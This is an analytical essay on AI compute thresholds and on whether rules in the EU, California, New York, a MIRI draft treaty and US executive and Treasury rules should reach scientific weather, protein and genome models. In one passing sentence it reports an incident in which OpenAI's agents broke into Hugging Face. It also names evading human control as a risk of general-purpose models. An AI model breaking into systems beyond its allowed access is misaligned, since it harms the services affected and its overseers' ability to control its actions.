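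Other fields have similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by asking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and investigates closely only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

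If a purpose-blind rule worked like this, a flagged weather model would lead to a notice and a short exchange between its developers and the regulator. The inquiry would end once they showed that the model only forecasts the weather. This is the best argument for the purpose-blind view, since the rule would flag some models it isn't aimed at, but developers could resolve those cases quickly.

To close the file, however, an official has to decide that the model really is a weather model and that weather models are of no concern. The rule therefore only postpones the question of purpose, and developers again have a reason to misdescribe their models when it comes up. The delay is still useful because by then the regulator knows that the run exists, how large it is and who is responsible, and can ask that developer for evidence instead of guessing from a chip's power draw.

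The advantage depends on a second stage, which an automatic shutdown would not have. Under an international ban on large training runs, a flag might amount to accusing a country of breaking the agreement.

### Where size stops separating the runs

A rule that ignores purpose would currently require few inquiries of this kind if its threshold were 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, because no known scientific run is that large. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP as "very cautious" and the most likely to include models that later prove harmless. The three largest biology runs all fall in that range. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, size no longer distinguishes scientific models from others, so a regulator would have to examine scientific models routinely.

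A lower threshold also weakens one of the main practical arguments for using compute. Heim and Koessler value compute thresholds partly because they spare universities and small companies, which can't afford the largest runs. At their admittedly optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. At the same rate, Evo 2's run would cost about $1.6 million and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about $700,000, which a well-funded research institute could pay. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning GPUs doubles every 2.1 years.

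Regulators have reasons to move thresholds in both directions. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, and warns that governments could struggle to oversee so many. This supports raising the threshold, which would suit scientists. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁵ and, for example, ten of the 165 models were scientific, they would make up only 6% of the regulator's list.

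Efficiency creates pressure in the other direction. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a statement of December 4, that most of the company's 2026 Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

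According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some capable models, because many recent gains in capability have come from better algorithms. He said the threshold had already left one serious incident outside regulation, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual training runs. Anthropic expects its own proposed threshold of 10²⁵ to affect it more than most other developers, because it believes it trains its models more efficiently.

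A fixed threshold could quickly become outdated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer a year from now could match the capability of today's 10²⁶ run with a sixth of the compute.

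The gain may be smaller for small runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little at low compute and much more at high compute, and gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. An estimate based on large models could therefore exaggerate how far the compute for a given capability will fall. The table compares the sixfold rate with an illustrative threefold rate and counts how many of the ten scientific models discussed above, from the first FourCastNet to EDEN, would exceed a threshold lowered to match the decline.

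| Years from now | Compute to match a 10²⁶ run, sixfold gains (FLOP) | Scientific models above it | Compute to match a 10²⁶ run, threefold gains (FLOP) | Scientific models above it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 0 | 10²⁶ | 0 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 0 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 0 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 0 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 6 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 |

At the sixfold rate, the threshold would reach Evo 2's size in a little over two years. If it started at 10²⁵, this would take ten months. The counts for later years are probably too low, because they leave out any larger scientific models trained in the meantime.

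If a rule is meant to catch any model with a certain dangerous capability, the regulator has to follow this decline by lowering the threshold, which will eventually cover the scientific runs. A rule meant to examine only the most capable models of the day can keep a high threshold for as long as their developers use far more compute than scientists do. A purpose-blind rule is much easier to defend for this second aim.

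### Is compute a good enough sign of risk?

The best-known critique of compute thresholds rejects the link they assume between compute and risk. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. The language model Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion, and Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B. Better data and training methods can make up for a lack of compute.

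Hooker also finds that the policies don't justify choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, grow with model size, but they already appear far below both thresholds. Anthropic's disclosure, made more than two years after the critique, supports Hooker's claim that the relationship between compute and capability changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work.

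Some of Hooker's evidence is less direct than it looks. The comparisons between models use parameter counts, but a compute threshold is set in operations. A model with a twentieth of the parameters takes as much compute to train if it learns from 20 times as much data. Several of the examples also compare newer models with older ones, so they show that methods improve over time, not that extra compute is useless to a developer who already has the latest methods.

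Defenders of thresholds accept much of the critique but dispute its conclusions. Heim and Koessler say that Hooker overlooks the limited role thresholds are meant to play. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the AI publication Transformer, argues that without a filter, regulators would have to require expensive safety tests for every new model, which would ruin many startups. It also notes that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, even though some small models beat some large ones. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well.

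These replies are persuasive for language models, but they don't transfer easily to science. Ten times the compute may make a language model better at programming, chemistry and persuasion all at once. The same increase may help a weather model forecast storms, but it brings the model no closer to being able to attack a computer network. Heim and Koessler recognize a version of this problem in biology. They write that data quality matters much more for specialized tools, such as those that predict protein structures, than for general-purpose models. The specialized tools also need so much less compute that any threshold low enough to include them would apply to a large number of developers.

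A more serious gap is that a training threshold doesn't cover what happens after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could become as powerful as those above it if its users run it with enough compute. A threshold that accounted for this would depend on how people use the model, and the purpose-blind rule would lose much of its simplicity.

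Hooker proposes two changes: a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures of performance. A percentile threshold could work badly for science unless the regulator chose the comparison group carefully. Most models are small, so Evo 2 would rank near the top among all new models, but not among leading language models.

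OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure for voluntary limits, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a raw language model predicts text. Kaplan supports sharing such figures but sees several drawbacks, and the measure doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. One incidental benefit is that a limit on text loss wouldn't apply to a scientific model that doesn't predict text, such as a weather model, so nobody would have to ask about its purpose. But unlike the number of operations, loss can't be measured from outside, so a verifier would need the model itself or the developer's cooperation.

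### What reporting would cost a laboratory

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* says that an overly broad registration rule would mean some extra paperwork for a few companies. It is hard to say whether the burden on universities and national laboratories would be as small, because little is documented about it.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal comes closest to a test case. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and owners of the largest clusters to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The department would then have sent them further questions. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) lists ownership and cybersecurity among the subjects of the reports. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

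The objections on record come mainly from business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw no adequate justification for quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the technology industry association CCIA, proposed reports once or twice a year. Both groups objected to the frequency of reports, which suggests that their members could accept some reporting. However, companies have lawyers and compliance departments, so their willingness to report is weak evidence of what a university laboratory could manage.

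Universities do take part in such consultations when they see a threat. COGR, an association of more than 220 research universities, wrote its *Response to Interim Final Rule* about a different Commerce Department rule from the same month, on export controls for advanced technologies. If universities had less to say about AI reporting, the most likely reason is that the threshold for models was far above anything they trained.

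Scientific computing came closer to the threshold for clusters, which was 10²⁰ operations a second. The climate project AERIS sustained about a tenth of that on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, and the machine's peak speed, which counts as its capacity, is higher. Omaar describes the proposed duties as falling on companies, so a public laboratory might have been exempt. Under a rule without that limit, a national laboratory could have to report its supercomputer long before any of its scientists trained a model large enough to require reporting.

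The dispute has since moved to the lower threshold that Anthropic favors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned in November 2026 that a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP could burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. Sacks put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times higher. The same concern would apply to a research institute whose training runs grew large enough, and the institute would have less revenue to pay for compliance.

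## The case for leaving narrow scientific training out

A rule could spare research institutes most of this burden by applying only to general-purpose models above a certain size. A weather model would then be exempt, however large it was. The European Union, California and New York all define the models they regulate in this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligent AI, has drafted an international agreement that is also meant to spare narrow models but limits training runs by their size.

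### Why generality matters

The argument is that the harms legislators want to prevent, such as planning a cyberattack, deceiving people on a large scale and evading human control, all require a mixture of skills. Language models acquire that mixture because they train on text about nearly everything. A model trained only on wind, pressure and temperature data cannot acquire it, however long it trains. EU legislators took a similar view of the gravest risks in the AI Act, which defines a "systemic risk" as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

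This view also addresses the worry that developers would pass off general-purpose models as scientific ones. If the law depends on what a model can do, a chatbot trained on many chemistry papers would still count as a chatbot, whatever its developer called it. This approach works well once a regulator can test the model, but less well during training, when the regulator has only the developer's plans to go on.

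The view is weakest where a narrow model might be dangerous by itself, as in biology.

### The European definition

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "significant generality" and is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Other developers must also be able to build it into a variety of products. The definition contains no numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore give developers a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

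- Its training took more than 10²³ FLOP.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

The second condition matters most for scientific models. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Computer code counts as text. The Commission also includes models that generate images or video from text because, although they are usually narrower, they can produce varied content.

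The first condition's threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the consultation draft had suggested 10²² FLOP. The Commission explains that several of its original reference models fell below 10²³ FLOP, but it judged them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover because universities and nonprofits had trained them purely for research. The tenfold increase was therefore partly a response to how researchers work. The threshold was still 10²³ FLOP in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

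The guidelines include eight examples of specialized models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that would fall outside the definition. A speech-transcription model meets both conditions, since it generates text, but it is still not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model for "weather patterns or physical systems" fails the second condition, and its narrow range of tasks supports the same conclusion. The Commission's hypothetical weather model would use about eight times the estimated training compute of FourCastNet 3, the largest weather run discussed above. "Physical systems" seems to cover most materials models too.

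The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk, applies only to general-purpose models. The developer of a weather model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have no duties under that part of the law, but might have some under another part, which regulates AI systems by their use. Mayer Brown lists critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, so a grid operator that relied on a forecasting model for safety could face obligations for that system.

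In its answers to common questions, the European Commission calls the test "not an absolute rule", and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A model may meet the test and still be narrow, or fail it and still be general. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), lawyers at DLA Piper complain that this leaves developers uncertain and forces them to assess their models' capabilities closely, though they suspect the vagueness is deliberate because the technology changes so fast.

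Recital 98 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the legal articles, points toward a broader reading. It suggests treating a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data through self-supervision at scale. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, so people don't have to label the examples. Microsoft's Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters and learned largely by predicting later weather from earlier weather. Aurora could therefore be a general-purpose model under a literal reading of the recital.

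That reading is unlikely to prevail. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites Court of Justice decisions that a recital can help interpret a provision but can't override it. The provision here requires a wide range of distinct tasks. Aurora can also predict air pollution and ocean waves, but that counts as a wide range only on a generous interpretation.

### The research exemption

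Article 2(6) of the AI Act also exempts models and systems built and supplied for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026, and the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still contains both exemptions.

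The research exemption in Article 2(6) is narrow. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reads it as covering only models that are both developed and used solely for research. An ordinary chatbot is not exempt just because a laboratory uses it in experiments. Recital 25, as quoted in the AI Act Explorer, confirms that the Act still applies to other AI systems used for research.

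The Act also distinguishes scientific research from product research but defines neither. Pistillo suggests borrowing the distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, scientific AI research would take place in controlled conditions and at laboratory scale.

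The analogy fits scientific foundation models awkwardly. Evo 2's developers trained it on 2,048 H100s, and it isn't obvious that this counts as laboratory scale. The purpose of these models is also hard to classify. Basecamp Research developed EDEN to design therapies, which looks like product research, at least once the company has a particular drug in mind. A weather service that issues daily forecasts from a model is using it to provide a public service, whatever the model's origins.

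*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that legislators didn't account for AI researchers' common practice of publishing models alongside their papers on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Pistillo quotes a legal analysis by Hacker and colleagues, who think any public release probably ends the research exemption, because the developer can no longer say that research is the model's only purpose. On that reading, Evo 2 lost the exemption when its developers made it available for anyone to download.

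The main protection for scientific models is therefore the definition of a general-purpose model, and the research exemption adds only weak protection. Pistillo cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, as an example of a model that is not general-purpose, even though the company and its drug-discovery affiliate, Isomorphic Labs, use it in their own work.

The Act's timing also limits what a training detector could contribute. Under Recital 97, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A detector would flag the training run during that period, so even a correct flag on a language model wouldn't show that the model was subject to the law yet. The main exception is the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, where the duty to notify the Commission can begin before training ends.

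### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model", the kind the law regulates, if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes.

A model can fall outside the law by being narrow or by being small. At present, size alone excludes every known scientific model. The generality conditions would matter only if scientific runs grew enormously or the legislature lowered the threshold. Anthropic's preferred threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would make it easier for a scientific run to exceed the limit, and a weather center whose run did so would need the generality conditions to keep its model outside the law.

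New York's RAISE Act now uses essentially the same definition as California's law, but the version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 did not require a model to be general. It covered any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, which would have included a sufficiently large weather model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments modeled on California's law.

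### A draft agreement that starts from size

MIRI's proposal has a much more drastic aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", possibly for decades. The agreement would stop more capable general models while still "allowing safe and beneficial narrow AI models to be created".

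Article VIII of the draft restricts research by subject and names climate modeling and materials science as permitted fields. But Article IV restricts training by size, and Article II defines a "training run" as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters, whatever the AI is for. A scientist would therefore have to comply with both Article VIII and Article IV.

| Size of training run | Treatment under the draft agreement |
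|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

FourCastNet 3 belongs to a permitted field, but its training run, at roughly 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, falls in the middle band. Before starting, the developers would have to give the coalition's technical body access to all their training code and data, along with an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities.

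The developers would also be limited to techniques on an approved list. Someone would have to add FourCastNet 3's spherical operations to that list before the developers could use them. A government could therefore hold up a climate model even though the agreement permits climate modeling.

The hardware rules are also broad. Any group of connected AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and the draft lists "every supercomputer" as an example. A weather center that used its AI chips only to solve the equations of the atmosphere would still be monitored, because it could use the same chips for training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

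Some well-known scientific models would nevertheless fall below both limits. GraphCast trained on 32 TPU v4 chips, which have a combined peak speed of about nine H100s, and Aurora trained on 32 A100s, which match about ten. Each run also probably used less than 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s at 40% utilization would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. The thresholds would therefore cover the largest recent weather model but not the ones from a few years ago.

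The agreement would restrict biology more. ESM3, Evo 2 and EDEN each took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so it would have prohibited all three runs by default.

Article IV lets the technical body authorize carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, but the United States and China can each veto a carve-out. A carve-out might allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve runs in the middle band. Weather forecasting would be an easy candidate. Until the coalition granted a carve-out, a weather-model run would face the same default as a language-model run of the same size.

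Scher and colleagues put size first because, they argue, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous general model, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of three a year in the estimate they cite. They also expect the parties to distrust one another. Under Article II, the coalition would assume that any unauthorized AI development beyond the limits was aimed at superintelligence.

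This presumption is defensible in a treaty between rivals, where a government might disguise a language model as a scientific one. It would be hard to justify in an ordinary domestic law, because it makes scientists prove their work is harmless before they can begin. The drafters acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and say it shouldn't apply to obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

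### Three test cases

The definitions are easiest to compare using specific models. FourCastNet 3 predicts only the weather. ESM3 performs many tasks, but only on proteins. Intern-S1, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in 2025, combines scientific data with ordinary language.

#### A weather model

FourCastNet 3 is the simplest case, and only the MIRI draft would cover it. The model narrowly exceeds the EU's compute threshold if the estimate of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP is right, but it produces weather fields on a grid and can't generate language or pictures from text. The European Commission treats a much larger weather model as out of scope. California's definition excludes FourCastNet 3 on every ground, because its data are narrow, its output is specialized and its training compute was nearly a thousand times too small.

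#### A protein model

ESM3 is harder to classify because generality is a matter of degree. The model can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, propose a sequence for a desired structure, and suggest what a protein does, and researchers can adapt it to more tasks. Biologists consider these tasks distinct, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks may see them all as one narrow skill.

ESM3 was trained with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the EU's compute threshold, so whether the EU's rules cover it depends on whether it generates language. The Commission's reasons for singling out language make it implausible to count proteins as text, though a very literal reader might do so because biologists write them as strings of letters. A string of amino acids doesn't let a model explain an argument or discuss a plan. The same question arises for DNA models such as Evo 2, which output long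 sequences of four letters.

A model that fails the test can still exceptionally count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers published before the guidelines, says that a model can be general even if its developers made it particularly good at "a number of tasks in a specific domain". This could mean that breadth within biology is enough, but given the guidelines that followed, it seems more likely to mean only that a broad language model remains general after a developer specializes it for medicine. Recital 98 again favors inclusion, since ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and learned by filling in hidden parts of its data.

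ESM3 probably falls outside the European definition, but the wording leaves some doubt. California's wording leaves a similar doubt, because a dataset of proteins from all branches of life is broad for biology but narrow compared with the internet. The law's size threshold means that nobody has to resolve this yet.

#### A model of science and language

Intern-S1 is based on Qwen3, a 235-billion-parameter language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers in Shanghai added a component for images and trained the model further on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them from scientific fields. Intern-S1 can work with molecular formulas and protein sequences, but it can also hold a conversation and solve general reasoning problems.

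Intern-S1 uses about 28 billion parameters per token, so the standard formula gives roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP for this extra training. Qwen3 uses 22 billion parameters per token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is around 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold for systemic risk and far below California's threshold. Under the European test, Intern-S1 is clearly a general-purpose model, regardless of its large share of scientific data.

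Under European Commission guidelines, a developer that adapts someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Shanghai laboratory that trained Intern-S1 used about 18% of the original compute for its scientific training, so it would not have become the provider of a new general-purpose model, even though this was one of the larger scientific training runs on record.

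The MIRI draft leads to the opposite result. The laboratory was continuing the training of an existing model, so the limit would be 10²³ FLOP, and the run used about eight times that much. The European approach is lenient because the original developer has already documented most of the model, whereas the MIRI draft treats further training as a concern because the model is already capable.

| | FourCastNet 3 | ESM3 | Intern-S1 |
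|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | About 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | About 5.6 × 10²⁴, including Qwen3 |
| EU: general-purpose? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| California and New York: frontier model? | No | No, too small | No, too small |
| MIRI draft, without a carve-out | Needs approval | Prohibited | Scientific training prohibited |

NatureLM, a 2025 model from Microsoft, is hard to classify as narrow or general. Its developers trained it on about 143 billion tokens of text, small molecules, proteins, DNA, RNA and materials, so that a chemist can ask for a molecule in ordinary words. The version with 8 billion parameters started from Meta's Llama 3 8B. The scientific training took only about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, but training Llama 3 8B had already taken some 7 × 10²³. With that included, NatureLM passes the EU's compute threshold, and it can write text. Only tests could establish whether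 it kept enough of Llama's general ability to still do a wide range of things well. Under the MIRI draft, the scientific run would be too small to need approval.

Scientific models built on language models are a problem for an exclusion based on narrow training. A language interface is useful to scientists, and starting from a finished language model is cheaper than building one. If this becomes the usual way to make scientific models, the exclusion will cover little besides forecasting models and pure sequence models. Regulators would then have to rely on size, or on tests of dangerous abilities, for most scientific models.

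### Judging generality before the model exists

A common objection is that nobody knows how general a model is until its training has finished. Language models have acquired abilities that their developers didn't plan, and a rule meant to prevent a dangerous model has to apply before anyone builds it. Developers can, however, estimate compute in advance.

The objection is weak for many scientific models, because developers choose the training data and the form of the output before training starts. A model that can output only wind, temperature and pressure at points on a grid will never write a sentence, however long it trains, and neither will a materials model that outputs energies and forces. A developer can also describe in advance two of California's three conditions, the breadth of the data and the developer's design for the model.

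European regulators already use predictions to some extent. A developer planning a very large general-purpose model has to estimate its compute before the main training run. If the developer argues that the model won't match the most advanced ones, the European Commission accepts forecasts of test results as evidence, including those based on scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's structure, training data, inputs and outputs. The developer has the burden of proof and must keep meeting its obligations while the Commission considers the case.

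That procedure applies only to general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but a regulator could adapt it for large scientific runs. The Commission can withdraw its decision if the facts change substantially or the developer's information turns out to be wrong. A scientific exemption on the same terms would lapse if, say, the developer of a protein model began training it on large amounts of ordinary text. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the coalition's technical body approves a set of small changes in advance and developers report any they make. Both versions work only if someone can check the data and code, since the developer could lie about them.

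Predictions of whether a model will be narrow are least reliable when its training mixes scientific and general data. A developer can say in advance that half the data will be scientific, but that doesn't determine how well the finished model will program or argue. The starting point is more informative. A capable language model is already general-purpose, and there is little reason to expect that some further training on chemistry will make it narrow. A regulator could reasonably presume that a run starting from such a model is general-purpose and let the developer show otherwise by testing the finished model.

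## The case for watching some biological training more closely

Leaving narrow models out of a rule makes sense only if they are harmless. That seems a safe assumption for a model that outputs wind and pressure, but less so for one that designs proteins or genomes, because capabilities that help a biologist design a vaccine might also help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would miss every such biological model known so far. On the third view, rules should set a lower threshold for this kind of training and leave most other science alone.

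### The American threshold of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations.

The order required developers to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities. Until official guidance on testing existed, developers also had to report any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop or acquire. The order didn't limit training or require a license.

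Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, and the biological one didn't match the order's description of the models to be reported. The reports were meant to cover "dual-use foundation models", defined as models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in a wide range of contexts. The largest ESMC protein model doesn't meet that definition, because it has only 6 billion parameters and was trained only on proteins, but its training compute was more than twice the biological threshold. Its developer probably had to report it anyway, since the interim thresholds applied to "any model".

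It is also unclear whether the order covered universities. It required "companies" to report models, but required companies, individuals and other organizations to report large computing clusters. On a literal reading, a university could have trained a large genome model without reporting it. Universities develop most published biology models, so this could have been a serious gap, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

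At first, the biological threshold affected almost nobody. In its 2024 survey of nearly 100 biological sequence models, Epoch AI found only one above it, the Chinese model xTrimoPGLM-100B, which exceeded it by a factor of six. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it. ESM3, ESMC, Evo 2 and EDEN have all exceeded it since, so the drafters set it slightly ahead of the field. The threshold would have given the government early notice of the largest biology training runs with little burden on everyone else.

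### The Treasury's investment rule

A second American rule still has a biological threshold. The Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program, in effect since January 2, 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. The size of a company's training runs can determine whether Americans may invest in it, though the rule doesn't regulate training itself. The table shows the thresholds from CustomsMobile's copy of the rule.

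| Compute used to train the company's AI system (FLOP) | Trained mainly on biological sequences | Trained mainly on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ | No restriction based on size | No restriction based on size |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Investor must notify the Treasury | Investor must notify the Treasury |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Investment prohibited | Investor must notify the Treasury |
| Above 10²⁵ | Investment prohibited | Investment prohibited |

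The ban threshold is ten times lower for biology, a much smaller difference than in the executive order. The notification threshold is the same for all types of data, so an American investing in a Chinese company with a weather model the size of FourCastNet 3 might have to notify the Treasury.

Errors in estimating compute could have legal consequences. Investing in a Chinese company that trained a new protein model the size of xTrimoPGLM, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, would require notification. An investor who estimated the run from its chips and assumed 40% utilization would get about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and wrongly conclude that the investment was illegal. Underestimating the compute would be worse, because the rule also applies to investors who merely had "reason to know" the relevant facts.

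The biological threshold may not last much longer. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed a replacement rule that would ban American investment in Chinese companies developing any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). Comments on the proposal are due by December 7, 2026, and the final rule is due by March 13, 2027. The current rule stays in force until then, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

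The proposal would also ban investment in much of Chinese biotechnology, including companies that use biological systems to make drugs or biofuels. Rhodium Group had expected something more cautious, because American officials had long hesitated to restrict biotechnology when they didn't know how to define its sensitive parts. The Treasury has largely avoided that problem by setting few technical limits.

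For AI, the new rule would ignore both purpose and size. A Chinese start-up with a small weather model would apparently be as off-limits as one with a large genome model. This is weak evidence against biological thresholds elsewhere, because a rule meant to keep American money out of a rival's industry doesn't need to be precise. The rule also affects few people. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, including those for semiconductors. A domestic safety rule this broad would cover more than a thousand biology models.

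### When biology is only part of the data

Executive Order 14110 has 33 definitions, including one for "synthetic biology", but none for "primarily" or "biological sequence data". If "primarily" means more than half, a developer could train a model on a large amount of biological sequence data and stay exempt by adding even more data of other kinds.

Epoch AI cites Galactica, a 2022 language model with 120 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on scientific text and sequences from large biological databases, using more than 10²³ operations. The lower threshold probably did not cover Galactica because most of its training data were not biological, and its training used far too few operations to reach the general threshold.

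A larger model could train on much more biological data and still be exempt from the order's reporting requirement. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP typically processes around 10 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that the main public databases hold about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. Assuming an average of 250 amino acids per sequence, these total 1.75 trillion tokens, or 17.5% of the run's data. Training on them would use about 1.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than ESM3's entire training run and over 17 times the biological threshold.

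Models that start from a finished language model are another difficulty. NatureLM started from Llama 3 8B, which had already been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so NatureLM's scientific data make up only about 1% of the total. They are a larger share if the scientific run is counted separately, but that run used far less than 10²³ FLOP. NatureLM falls outside the rule either way.

One remedy would be to count only the compute spent on biological data. If C is the total compute and b the biological share of the tokens, the rule would apply when

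b × C > 10²³.

This closes the gap but greatly widens the rule. The rule would then cover a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP if just 1% of its data were biological sequences, and one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP if the share were 0.1%. Whether that is desirable depends on how much a model learns from such a small share. Epoch AI suggests that large mixed models may match or outperform smaller, purely biological ones, but doesn't test this.

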